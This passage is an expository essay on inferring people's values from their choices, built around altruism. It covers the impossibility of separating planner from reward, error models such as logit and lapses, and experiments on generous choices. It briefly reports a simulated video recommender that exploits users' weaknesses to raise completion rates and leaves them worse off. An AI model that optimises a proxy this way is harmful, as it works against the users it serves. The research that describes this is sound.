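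A further proof shows that reversing both parts of any compatible pair, including the sensible one, leaves the behaviour unchanged. The reward function is replaced by its negative, and the new planner does with each reward function what the old planner would have done with its negative, so the two reversals cancel. If one description has the woman valuing the stranger's gain and pursuing it competently, the other has her hating that gain and reliably doing the opposite of what would serve her. The second program is longer by about two minus signs, so a system that weights explanations by length would favour the sensible one slightly at most. In a language built around minimising instead of maximising, it would favour the other. No observation could correct this, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

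Other penalties have similar problems. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the planner that comes with a reward of zero, and penalising only complicated planners favours the one that simply takes the highest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that penalising slow programs doesn't help either. Armstrong explains the argument in plainer language in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. Rohin Shah points out in an introductory note that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every method that machine-learning engineers use to favour simple models, although he takes it as a sign that those methods would fail too.

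The argument so far does not show that a preference for simplicity would favor a degenerate pair over the sensible one. The sensible pair might be the shortest, with the degenerate pairs only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible pair is not the shortest, but they state this only as a conjecture (their Conjecture 9) and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

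"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that a sensible pair of planner (how a person chooses) and reward function (what the person wants) has to contain a great deal of information about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner has to include the size of this effect for each product and each person. The paper also argues that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people assess their own values differently when survey questions are reordered. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of deriving values from behaviour, and none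 has succeeded.

For the conjecture to hold, the sensible pair must be more complicated than the shortest description of the behaviour, which is itself very complicated. These arguments show only that the pair is complicated. If the brain produces behaviour through something like values and a planner, the shortest program for the behaviour may already contain both. Defenders of the conjecture can answer that a sensible pair also determines how badly mistaken each act is, and that nobody has found a short way to compute this from behaviour. Neither side has a proof. The first theorem and the reversal of signs hold even if the conjecture is false, so simplicity alone still could not be relied on to distinguish a generous person from a spiteful one.

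### Altruism as a value and altruism as a bias

A designer can exclude the strangest pairs by hand. A reader commenting on Armstrong's post suggests that if a man picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, we can reject any reward function on which he preferred the stabbing. Armstrong replies that rejecting a particular reward function is easy, but that very many remain, and ruling them all out would amount to writing the right one by hand. Self-sacrifice poses a more specific difficulty, because two sensible explanations can predict exactly the same choices.

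Suppose Ruth values other people's gains with an altruism weight a. An option x brings her m(x) dollars and brings others g(x) dollars, so its value to her is

U(x) = m(x) + a·g(x).

She chooses by logit with noise scale μ. Carl values only his own money, so an option's value to him is m(x). But before he chooses, his planner adds a times what others would gain, which gives the option a score of

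m(x) + a·g(x),

and he then chooses by logit on the scores, with the same μ. The logit formula uses only these totals. Ruth's and Carl's totals are equal for every option, so they choose each option with the same probability, whatever the prices, the number of options or the number of people affected.

With a = 0.5, μ = $5 and a gift that costs $10, their choices look like this:

| Stranger receives | Value of giving to Ruth | Value of giving to Carl | Carl's score for giving | How often each of them gives |
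|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | −$4 | −$10 | −$4 | 31% |
| $20 | $0 | −$10 | $0 | 50% |
| $30 | $5 | −$10 | $5 | 73% |
| $60 | $20 | −$10 | $20 | 98% |

Any two rows are enough to separate altruism from noise under this model. The rates of 31% and 73% correspond to log odds of −0.8 and 1, so 12a − 10 = −0.8μ and 30a − 10 = μ, and the only solution is a = 0.5 and μ = 5. An observer who has watched both people at several prices therefore knows that neither is a selfish person pressing keys at random, but cannot tell which is Ruth. Watching them in different groups would not help, because Carl's planner adds the same weight in every group.

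Carl is a plausible character. He might be unable to bear a disappointed face when he chooses, and wish that he could. Whether the weight his planner adds counts as a bias depends on the designer's standard of error. The same total weight can also be divided between values and planner in any proportion. A person who values others' gains at 0.2 and whose planner adds 0.3 would make the same choices as Carl, and so would a person who values them at 0.9 and whose planner subtracts 0.4. By their own values, the first gives too often and the second too seldom.

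In Bayesian terms, new evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. If a system starts out 70% confident that it is watching Ruth rather than Carl, it will still be 70% confident after a million gifts. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to a theory on which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can separate that theory from Einstein's, but this doesn't matter to physicists because both theories give the same predictions. The difference between Ruth and Carl does matter to a machine that acts for them, because setting up a hundred gifts of $10 that each bring a stranger $30 would leave Ruth better off by the equivalent of $500 but Carl $1,000 poorer, with nothing he values in return.

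### Ambiguities that do less harm

Other ambiguities in IRL are less serious. For example, doubling both the noise scale and all of a person's rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting the noise scale to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units. This choice of units doesn't change the altruism weight, which is the value of a dollar to somebody else divided by the value of a dollar to oneself.

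Another ambiguity arises when choices follow one another over time. Suppose a woman's reward function gives her a bonus of 5 for whatever she does while she is at a soup kitchen. The bonus doesn't affect what she does there, since every act earns it, but it does make going there more attractive. Now subtract the bonus, discounted for the delay, from every act that would take her there. The attraction disappears, and she behaves exactly as she would have done without either change. This is called reward shaping. In general, a reward r(s, a) for act a in situation s can become

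r(s, a) + c(s) − γ·E[c(s′)]

without changing behaviour, where c is any function of the situation, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the situation that follows. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) includes the theorem that this is the only ambiguity left once the observer knows how situations follow from acts, how the person discounts the future, and that the person chooses by the logit rule applied to long-run value.

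An analyst can remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one act, for instance by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero, but many purposes don't require this. Van der Laan and colleagues show that all the reward functions that fit the behaviour give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as acts keep the same consequences. A machine could use any of them and still give the woman the right advice about volunteering.

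All of this assumes the logit planner. Applied to Carl, the method would return Ruth's reward function, with a confidence interval that narrowed as he made more gifts. Armstrong and Mindermann separate the two kinds of ambiguity on these grounds. Observers can resolve shaping by watching an optimal person in enough different environments, but adding environments does not reveal whether a person is optimal.

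### When people don't look closely

Limited attention is another reason people's choices can fail to reflect their values. Someone who gives to street collectors half the time may be torn about giving, or may care a good deal but often miss the collectors while looking at their phone.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a choice between two options by writing the log odds of choosing one over the other as

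η + β·Δ

where Δ is how much better the option would seem after full deliberation, β is how much of that difference the person notices, and η is a default tendency that has nothing to do with merit, such as a habit of picking whichever option comes first. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate the three. The proof resembles that of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem: pick any values of Δ and β, and set η to whatever is left over.

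A donor who chooses charity A over charity B 62% of the time has log odds of about 0.5 for A. She may think A slightly better and pay full attention (Δ = 0.5, β = 1), or think it far better and hardly look (Δ = 5, β = 0.1). She may think the two equal and favour the top of the list (Δ = 0, η = 0.5). Or she might much prefer B if she read about both, but she hardly looks and has a strong habit of ticking the first box (Δ = −5, β = 0.1, η = 1).

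Even when the analyst knows β and there is no default, inattention increases the number of choices needed to find out which charity she prefers. That number grows with 1/β², so if she is a tenth as attentive, the analyst needs about a hundred times as many choices.

Ignoring attention can also reverse a ranking even when most people choose correctly in every pair. In an adaptation of Xing's example, people on reflection rank charity A above B and B above C. They choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time, because C's fault is easy to see next to B. If an analyst samples the three pairs equally and fits one score to each charity, B gets the highest score because it is easy to compare with C.

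Real comparisons show this kind of inconsistency. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers, and rejected the hypothesis that any single set of scores produced them. The misfit was small, and the votes are weak evidence about its cause, which could be uneven attention or the pooling of different people's votes on different questions.

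### Modelling particular biases

People judge each other's values and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. These "normative assumptions" concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Practical methods of preference inference differ mainly in which normative assumptions they add.

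In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) list particular biases and infer them together with the preferences. Their simulated people may hold false beliefs, such as thinking a closed noodle shop is open. They may also discount the future hyperbolically, which makes a treat especially tempting when it is close. Only some foresee this weakness in themselves.

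In one test, a person eats at a donut shop on two trips out of three. On the other, they take a longer route to a vegetarian cafe that avoids passing a donut shop. A model that ignores temptation infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. A model that includes temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because the detour makes sense for somebody who knows they would give in. Of 50 human judges who saw the same trips, 54% also chose the cafe, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result doesn't rule out an even split. The models could only be checked against human judgement, because nobody knew the person's "true" preference, and Evans and colleagues call finding a better standard a priority.

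The method also applies to giving. A woman who crosses the road to avoid a collector, but gives when one catches her, resembles the diner on the long route. If the list of biases includes giving in to pressure, the system may infer that she would rather keep her money. But she might instead dislike street collectors and donate online. For Ruth and Carl, a designer could add Carl's planner to the list, but the system's confidence in it would stay at the prior probability the designer chose. The method assumes that the list contains the right biases and that the designer has given them reasonable prior probabilities.

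If that assumption is correct, bias can make inference easier. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases rational behaviour carries no information about a person's reward function, while biased behaviour identifies it completely if the observer knows the bias. In their driving simulation, a driver who plans far ahead merges into the same gap however much they care about speed. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed, and merges normally if they care less. With four possible reward functions, observing the short-sighted driver removed about half of the system's uncertainty, while observing the far-sighted driver removed almost none.

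Gifts work in the same way. A perfectly consistent person who can give up $10 to bring a stranger $30 will always give if the weight a is above one third, so an observer can't tell a weight of 0.4 from one of 0.9. Under logit choice with μ = $5, a person with a weight of 0.4 gives 60% of the time and one with a weight of 0.9 gives 97% of the time. An observer who knows the noise scale can therefore work out the weight from how often the person gives. Similarly, an observer who knew that a planner adds 0.3 to a person's concern for others could subtract it from the fitted weight and recover the value. The simulations also suggest that the observer doesn't need an exact model, since assuming the right type of bias often worked much better than assuming logit choice, even when the assumed strength was wrong. But Chan and colleagues chose the biases of their simulated people, and a real donor's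 planner can't be observed directly.

Uncertainty about the facts can also make choices more informative. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions in which a person has to trade one kind of mistake against another. Suppose a woman gives a man his train fare whenever she thinks there is at least a one in four chance that he is honest. Then she treats refusing an honest man as three times as bad as paying a liar. If she only met people who were obviously honest or obviously lying, she would act the same whether the ratio was 3 or 30, and an observer would learn much less. In this restricted setting, observers can recover the trade-off even from people who do not decide optimally. This does not solve Carl's problem, because a person who cares equally about both mistakes, but whose planner triples the importance of refusing an honest man,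 has the same one-in-four threshold as a person who cares three times as much about refusing him.

### Learning the planner from other tasks

A designer who doesn't want to list biases can try to learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tested this in small simulated grid worlds, where artificial people with various biases moved towards squares with different rewards. A neural network learned how these people planned, then inferred the rewards from their movements. This requires assuming that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough to escape the impossibility result, so the researchers tried adding two more.

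In one version, the system was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards for the rest. Acting on the inferred rewards earned on average about 90% of the best possible score, compared with 80% for a system that assumed logit choice and 67% for one that assumed perfect planning. In the other, the system was given none of the rewards but started from a planner trained to be optimal and adjusted it to fit the observed choices. This earned about 86% on average, compared with about 3% without the near-rational start.

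The gain from learning the planner was smaller than the loss from approximating it with a neural network. For an artificial person who planned perfectly, an exact model of planning earned 98%, while the learned planners earned about 87%. That loss may shrink as networks improve, but a harder problem for self-sacrifice would remain.

A designer could try to learn Carl's planner from tasks in which his values are already known. A puzzle that he solves alone for money might qualify, but nobody else gains from it, so his planner adds nothing and looks ordinary. A task in which somebody else gains would reveal the added weight only if the designer already knew how much Carl valued that person's gain, which is what the designer is trying to learn. Another approach is to start by assuming that Carl is nearly rational. A rational planner adds no weight, so a system that departs from this assumption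 only to improve the fit would attribute all the weight to Carl's values and treat him like Ruth. This may be a sensible default, since it assumes that people give because they value what others gain, but it is the designer's choice, and none of Carl's gifts could show it to be wrong.

### Borrowing people's own judgements

If people share normative assumptions, a system could learn them from people. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give some examples of these assumptions: somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and such anger is not good; moral values matter more than tastes; and people would like to be rid of their unconscious prejudices. Gorman and Armstrong think that a full list would be too long to write by hand, and that designers will have to try some assumptions, see what the system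 does, and revise them.

They also simulate what can go wrong in the meantime, using a system that recommends one video a day and earns a reward if the user watches to the end. Users finish videos that match their preferences, but also videos that exploit their weaknesses, for instance with cliffhangers. A system that knew both the preferences and the weaknesses got users to finish 77% of its videos and left them worse off than if they had done something else. One that picked the video each user would like best got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off. A charity's fund-raising software could go wrong in the same way if it treated every completed donation as proof that the donor's preferences had been satisfied.

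This approach is weaker for self-sacrifice because people agree less about it than about shouting. Some would call a large gift to strangers admirable and others would call it foolish, and a system that follows the majority in its training data will adopt the majority's view of how much generosity is normal. The giver's own judgement seems a better guide. If Carl said he wished he gave less, most people would take that as strong evidence that he is not Ruth. That is reasonable, but it adds an assumption. What Carl says is part of his behaviour, so the policy π already includes it, and the observer has to assume that on this subject his words reflect his values more faithfully than his gifts do.

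### Looking at how the person chose

Observers might also learn something from how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who must call or fold. She may want to win the money, or to flatter her opponent Bob by losing to him. Her cards suggest that she will win, but Bob's confident manner suggests that she will lose. She calls, which would make sense if she wants the money and is relying on the cards, or if she wants to lose and is relying on Bob's manner. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the variable labelled "cards" really represents the cards, and human brains have no such labels.

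Response times are cruder evidence, but they are easier to collect. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the size of the true difference each time. A single choice carried almost no information about that size, but response times carried some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times may also help distinguish a donor who finds two charities equally good from one who has not noticed an important difference, though judging angles is much simpler than choosing between charities.

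Response times are less useful for telling Ruth from Carl. If the time a person takes depends on how far apart the options' totals are, Ruth and Carl will take equally long, because each option has the same total for both of them. A brain scan might show that concern for the stranger enters Carl's decision late and through the same circuits as fear of disapproval. But to conclude that the concern is a bias, the observer would still have to assume that Carl doesn't value what those circuits add.

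Armstrong uses a simpler example to show why even complete knowledge of an agent's decision process may not reveal what it wants. An agent starts by repeatedly pressing the first of two buttons, and it changes buttons whenever an outsider presses a switch. That is its entire program. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it to do so. Or the switch may change what it wants. A fund-raiser's appeal could likewise push a donor into a gift against her wishes, remind her of something she already cared about, or give her a new concern.

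## How the choice of error model decides the reading

Behaviour alone does not reveal a person's planner, so a designer has to assume one. Besides assuming that people make mistakes, the designer must decide whether mistakes become rarer as the loss from them grows, and whether people err more often towards generosity than towards selfishness. Two systems given the same gift as evidence and the same estimate of how common altruists are can reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about mistakes.

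### When mistakes can only look generous

In *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments*, Harbaugh and Krause ran the public goods game with children, most aged 6 to 12. The children played in groups of six, and each child got five poker chips a round to spend later on pencils, toy planes and stuffed animals. Each chip a child put in the common pot earned every child in the group a third of a chip, or two-thirds in another version. In the first round the children gave 2.1 chips on average, and only 16% gave nothing.

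Players can't give less than zero, so any mistake by a selfish player looks like a gift. Harbaugh and Krause warn that the game will therefore overstate children's altruism relative to adults' if children make more mistakes.

The bias depends on where a player's best choice lies in the range of possible gifts. Suppose players have $10 each and 10% of the time they pick an amount at random, which averages $5. A selfish player gives 50 cents on average, a player who wants to give everything averages $9.50, and one who wants to give $5 still averages $5. The same error rate makes selfish players look kinder and the most generous look less kind.

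The distribution of the children's gifts is more informative than the average. If all the children were selfish and their only errors were random picks, 84% of their choices would have to be random to produce an average of 2.1 chips, and about 30% of the children would give nothing. Logit choice also predicts that selfish children will give nothing more often than any other amount, because they lose more with each extra chip they give. But the most common gift was two chips, which 30% of the children gave. Neither model of selfish error fits this, but the children weren't necessarily altruists, since a child who didn't understand the game might have picked a number near the middle.

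As a check, Harbaugh and Krause had some of the children play a dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give to another who has no say. They expected few errors because the incentives are so clear, and they saw no reason for children to err more often towards giving too much than too little. That is doubtful for selfish children, who again do best by giving nothing and so can err only by giving. Gifts in this game correlated with first-round contributions to the pot, but not strongly with last-round ones. Experimenters can avoid this problem by redesigning the game so that even a selfish player does best by contributing something.

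### Does a larger sacrifice mean a clearer one?

Suppose one person in 1,000 would knowingly give up $100 for a stranger and does so 90% of the time when asked. Everyone else is selfish and gives only by mistake. If someone gives up $100, how likely are they to be one of the altruists?

Suppose first that mistakes follow logit choice with μ = 7.21, the noise scale at which a selfish person gives away $10 20% of the time. The odds that a selfish person gives away $100 are then exp(−100/7.21), or about one in a million. Among a million people there are 1,000 altruists, of whom 900 give, and 999,000 selfish people, of whom about one gives. The probability that a giver is an altruist is therefore about 99.9%.

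Now suppose instead that people have lapses. On 2% of occasions they choose at random between the two options, whatever is at stake, so a selfish person gives away the $100 on 1% of occasions. About 9,990 selfish people now give, along with the 900 altruists, and the probability that the giver is an altruist falls to about 8%.

Under logit choice, the evidence for altruism grows exponentially with the size of the gift, and at this noise scale every extra $5 roughly doubles the odds. Under the lapse model, an altruist is at most 90 times as likely to give as a selfish person (90% versus 1%), however large the gift. The table compares the models at different costs, holding the share of altruists and their 90% rate of giving fixed. The last column combines the two models, so people follow logit choice except when they lapse.

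| Cost of the gift | Selfish people who give, logit only | Probability that the giver is an altruist, logit only | Probability that the giver is an altruist, logit with 2% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $30 | 1.5% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| $50 | 0.1% | 48% | 7.6% |
| $100 | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 8.3% |

At $10 it makes no difference which model the designer chose. At $100 it decides the answer, although the designer may have tested both models only on small choices, where they look alike. (In practice fewer people would knowingly give $100 than $10, which would lower the probabilities further down the table in both columns.)

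In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software on people's choices between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. They used the logit formula but allowed for lapses by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people keep making some errors even when one clip is far better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) instead estimates this rate from data, and points out that Christiano and colleagues do not explain how they chose 10%. In the $100 example, a 10% lapse rate would reduce the probability of altruism from 8% to less than 2%.

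People probably lapse less often when giving away $100 than when judging clips in three to five seconds, and most of us check a large payment more carefully than a small one. The true lapse rate for large gifts may therefore be well below 2%. But it would have to be below about one choice in 550 for the giver to be more likely an altruist than not. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an observer would have to watch selfish people make about 3,300 choices of this size without seeing one accidental gift, and few systems will have such data.

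Under the lapse model, a second gift is stronger evidence of altruism than a larger one. If the same person gives up $100 twice, the probability of altruism is 89%, because a selfish person would have to lapse twice. This calculation assumes that the two lapses are independent. Someone who sets up a monthly payment by mistake will go on giving every month, and the later gifts add no evidence beyond the first.

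### What one slip does to the fitted values

The lapse rate also affects the values a system assigns to one person. Suppose a selfish woman receives 100 requests to give up $100 so that a stranger gets $100. She refuses 99 of them and accepts one by pressing the wrong button. A model with a 2% lapse rate predicts one such accident in 100 choices, so an altruism weight of zero fits her choices.

Logit choice without lapses cannot explain her gift so easily. If the system has already set μ at 7.21, it has to raise her altruism weight to 0.67 to account for the single gift. It will then predict that she prefers giving whenever her $100 would bring a stranger more than $150. If it keeps her weight at zero instead, it has to raise μ to about 21.8, and will predict that she gives away $10 on 39% of occasions. If the system has records of her smaller choices, they would show that this prediction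 is wrong.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how far a person's choices can depart from logit choice before a system that assumes it makes mistakes. One theorem shows that the system will still find the best course of action as long as the person has some chance of choosing every act and, in every situation, chooses the best acts most often. Another shows that the system will rank all possible courses of action correctly only if the person follows logit choice, though the system's assumed noise scale can be wrong.

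Random lapses meet the first condition but not the second. The woman keeps her money far more often than she gives it away, and the fitted weight of 0.67 correctly implies that she would rather keep $100 than have a stranger get $100. But the weight is wrong about how much she cares, and so about what she would do at other prices. The theorem about best actions also assumes that the system is given what the person does in every situation and can assign any reward to any act, so it does not cover a system that has data from only one price and sums up her concern for others in a single weight.

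People who usually choose the worse option by their own values fail both conditions. An example is someone who would rather not give but nearly always gives in to a collector. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that even very mild mistakes in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

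A designer can hedge by including several kinds of error and estimating them together with the values. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for language models playing a public goods game and two other games. Its statistical model has a weight on the partner's payoff, a logit noise parameter and a lapse rate, and allows for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last choice. Each language model faced 100 scenarios ten times, to show how variable its choices were, and another 400 once, to cover more kinds of trade-off.

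Abels and colleagues could check their results in a way that isn't possible with people, because they could tell the language models what to value. On a scale from 0 (caring only about one's own payoff) to 1 (caring only about the partner's), models instructed to be at 0 came out at 0.05 on average across the games, and those instructed to be at 1 came out at 0.93. Even so, a low contribution may come from little concern for others or from a failure to look ahead, and when the choices fit both explanations, the starting assumptions determine which one is inferred. Abels and colleagues assume that behaviour is close to optimal unless the data support departing from that assumption. Applied to human gifts, this would favour reading an ambiguous gift as a sign of what the person values.

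Another option is to let the noise differ from one observation to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard reward learning fits a single β to all of a person's judgements, which treats every departure from their values, including systematic bias, as uniform random noise. It proposes adjusting β so that judgements likely to be distorted count for less. A system could do the same for gifts made through a confusing form if it has evidence about the form. But if it lowers β for a gift only because the gift is large, it has assumed that large gifts are mistakes.

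### Why noise can favour generosity

Logit choice and random lapses describe only how often people choose wrongly. Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, model how wrong choices come about. They asked 51 men to make 180 choices each in a brain scanner. Each choice was between $50 each for the man and an anonymous partner, and a proposal that gave one of them more than $50 and the other less. A choice was generous if the man gave up money to benefit his partner, either by accepting less than $50 or by turning down more. The men chose generously 21% of the time on average, though some never did and one did so 61% of the time.

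Hutcherson and colleagues explain these choices with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough of it to decide. A running total starts at zero, and at each step it changes by

w_self × (own payment − 50) + w_other × (partner's payment − 50) + random noise.

The man accepts the proposal if the total reaches an upper threshold first, and rejects it if it reaches a lower one first. The total tends to drift towards the threshold for the option he values more, but noise can push it over the wrong one first. Higher thresholds make decisions slower and more accurate. The thresholds can also move closer together over time, so that if he takes long enough, he decides on little evidence.

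The average fitted weights were 0.006 for a man's own money and 0.001 for his partner's. By those weights, giving up $1 is worth it only if the partner gains more than $6. If a man with these weights sees a proposal of $80 for himself and $20 for his partner, his $30 gain adds 0.18 to the total at each step and his partner's $30 loss subtracts 0.03. Apart from the noise, the total rises by 0.15 per step, so he should accept. If he turns the proposal down, his generosity counts as an error under the model.

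Errors like this can make up a large part of all generous choices even if the noise is equally likely to flip a generous choice or a selfish one. If the selfish option is better by a man's own weights in 90 choices out of 100, and he gets 10% of each kind wrong, he makes nine generous choices by mistake and nine on purpose, so half of his generous choices are errors. Only one of his 82 selfish choices is a mistake, because he has far fewer opportunities to be selfish by accident.

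In the fitted models, similarly, an average of 49% of each man's generous choices were errors by his own weights, compared with 10% of his selfish ones. After allowing for their weights, men whose thresholds started lower or shrank faster also gave more. Two people who care equally about others can therefore give different amounts because one decides on less evidence.

The model predicts behaviour well overall. When Hutcherson and colleagues fitted it to half of each man's choices and used it to predict the other half, predicted and actual giving correlated at 0.94 across the men. But it fitted less well when a proposal required the man to accept less than $50, one of the two ways of being generous. Letting the weights and thresholds depend on who came out ahead improved the fit without changing the main conclusions.

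### Relief when a gift is reversed

Hutcherson and colleagues also looked for signs in the brain that the men regretted their generous choices. The men knew in advance that the computer would carry out each choice with a probability of 60% and otherwise give both players the option the man had not chosen. A man who keeps weighing the evidence after choosing may realise that he made a mistake, in which case a reversal should be a relief. If he stands by his choice, a reversal should disappoint him.

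The test measured activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead whose activity rises with the value of an outcome. Its response to having a choice reversed, relative to having it carried out, was greater after generous choices than after selfish ones. This difference was larger in men whose generous choices the model had more often classed as errors (correlation 0.43). The analysis controlled for how much money each player received, so getting more money does not by itself explain the result.

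This gives the theory some support, but less than the behavioural results do. The difference between generous and selfish choices had a p-value of 0.02 after correction within a region chosen in advance, which is a less demanding test than correction across the whole brain. Relief is also ambiguous. Someone whose generous choice is reversed has acted decently and still keeps the money, and he may enjoy that without thinking he chose wrongly. Someone who gives out of commitment, in Sen's sense, expects the gift to leave him worse off, so he too might be relieved when it is reversed.

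The 49% figure has a more basic limitation, because it treats the fitted weights as the man's true values. Those weights cover only his own money and his partner's. The default was an equal split, so if he cared about equality, he had a reason to turn down $80 for himself and $20 for his partner, and the model could not represent that reason. Suppose we subtract 0.0025 from the value of an offer for every dollar of difference between the two payments. The $60 gap then cancels the 0.15 advantage of accepting. A concern for equality less than half as strong as his concern for his own money would therefore be enough to remove the error. The same concern would not explain every generous choice, since accepting $20 so that the partner gets $80 also creates a gap.

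Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, studied almost the same task with a model that adds a weight on fairness. It also accounts for where people look, because a payment has less influence on the running total while they are looking at the other one, and for a tendency to choose generously or selfishly before seeing the numbers. (Time pressure did not consistently make people more or less generous.) With these additions, some of what the earlier model treated as noise can be explained by a value, a limit of attention or a habit. A designer who used the simpler model to filter out mistaken gifts would also remove some that people made out of a sense of fairness.

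### Harder sums and more giving

Witzig (2024) varied the amount of noise directly in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, which gives better evidence than inferring it from a fitted model. In the experiment, 300 students each made 240 choices between taking a sum of money for themselves and giving another sum to somebody else. Half, chosen at random, had to add two numbers to get each amount, such as €3.52 + €1.14. The other half saw the amount as a single number, such as €4.66.

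The students who had to add chose the selfish option 42.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% in the other group. Their choices also depended less on the payoffs. When the selfish option paid nothing, they chose it 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% in the other group. When it paid more than the other person would get, they chose it slightly less often than the other group.

Ordinary noise would explain the weaker response to the stakes, but not the whole change. Under logit choice, a larger μ brings every choice closer to 50–50 without moving the indifference point. Random lapses between two options do not move it either. In Witzig's experiment, however, students who saw plain amounts were indifferent when their own payment was 47% of the other person's, and students who had to add were indifferent at 53%. An analyst who took these figures as altruism weights would conclude that having to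 add made students care more about the other person.

Witzig also gave the same students a task with no recipient. They saw most of the same pairs of numbers again and had to say whether the first was larger than half of the second. This question has a right answer, and they earned money for speed and accuracy. Students who saw plain numbers picked the first number, which had been their own payment in the earlier task, 38.8% of the time. Those who had to add picked it 35.1% of the time. The harder sums therefore produced a shift similar to the one in the earlier task, even with nobody to be generous to.

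Witzig explains this with a model in which people have only a rough sense of the numbers and fill in the rest from what they expect. The person's estimate of the ratio between the two payments is a compromise:

ln(estimated ratio) = α × ln(perceived ratio) + (1 − α) × ln(expected ratio)

where the ratio is one's own payment divided by the other person's. The weight α gets smaller as the numbers become harder to read. Suppose somebody expects their own payment to be about half of the other's, and α is 0.8. If they perceive a ratio of 0.9, they will estimate it at 0.8, so giving seems cheaper than it is. If they perceive a ratio of 0.2, they will estimate it at 0.24, and giving seems more expensive. Whether the noise raises or lowers giving overall depends on what the person expects. Somebody who expected the two payments to be equal would become more selfish as the sums got harder.

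The altruism choices alone could not confirm this explanation. From those data, Witzig estimated the expected ratio at 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.65, so it could have been above or below 1. A model in which people read the money correctly and were unsure only of their own preferences fitted nearly as well. The number task gave a much clearer estimate of about one half, but using it to explain the gifts requires assuming that people misread numbers in the same way in both tasks. Students' noise levels in the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.16. When Witzig fitted both tasks together, a model that attributed all the noise to misread numbers fitted the altruistic choices considerably worse than one in which people were also unsure how much they cared about the other person.

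## Changing the cost, the benefit and the company to measure altruism and noise

### A second price

The three accounts of the person who gives away $10 on 20% of occasions agree only as long as the stranger receives $30. Suppose the stranger now receives $60 and the gift still costs $10. Giving changes the person's utility by 60a − 10 dollars, and the three predictions come apart:

| Altruism weight a | Noise scale μ | Rate of giving when the stranger gets $30 | Rate of giving when the stranger gets $60 |
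|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.21 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 2.89 | 20% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 20% | Nearly 100% |

Only the selfish and erratic person ignores the larger gain. For the person with a weight of 0.2, the value of a gift rises from −$4 to $2. For the person with a weight of 0.3, a gift is now worth $8, eleven times their noise scale, so they almost never refuse.

An observer can also calculate the altruism parameter a and the noise parameter μ directly. If a gift costs c and brings the stranger g, the log odds of giving are (a·g − c)/μ. An extra dollar for the stranger raises the log odds by a/μ, and an extra dollar of cost lowers them by 1/μ. Suppose giving costs $10, and a person gives 20% of the time when the stranger gets $30 and 60% of the time when the stranger gets $60. The log odds rise from −1.386 to 0.405, a difference of 1.79, so 30a/μ = 1.79. Substituting this into the formula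 for the $30 gift gives 1.79 − 10/μ = −1.386, so μ = $3.15 and a = 0.19.

If the observer saw 50 choices at each price, the standard error would be about 0.014 for a and about $0.76 for μ. A hundred choices would thus measure the altruism weight fairly well and the noise scale roughly. Both standard errors are right only if the choices are independent and the person's values stay the same, which is doubtful for somebody who gets bored or starts to feel that they have given enough.

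A third price tests the model. With these values, the person should give about 94% of the time when the stranger gets $100. If they still give 60% of the time, the model is missing something. They may have lapses or be following a rule that doesn't depend on the amount.

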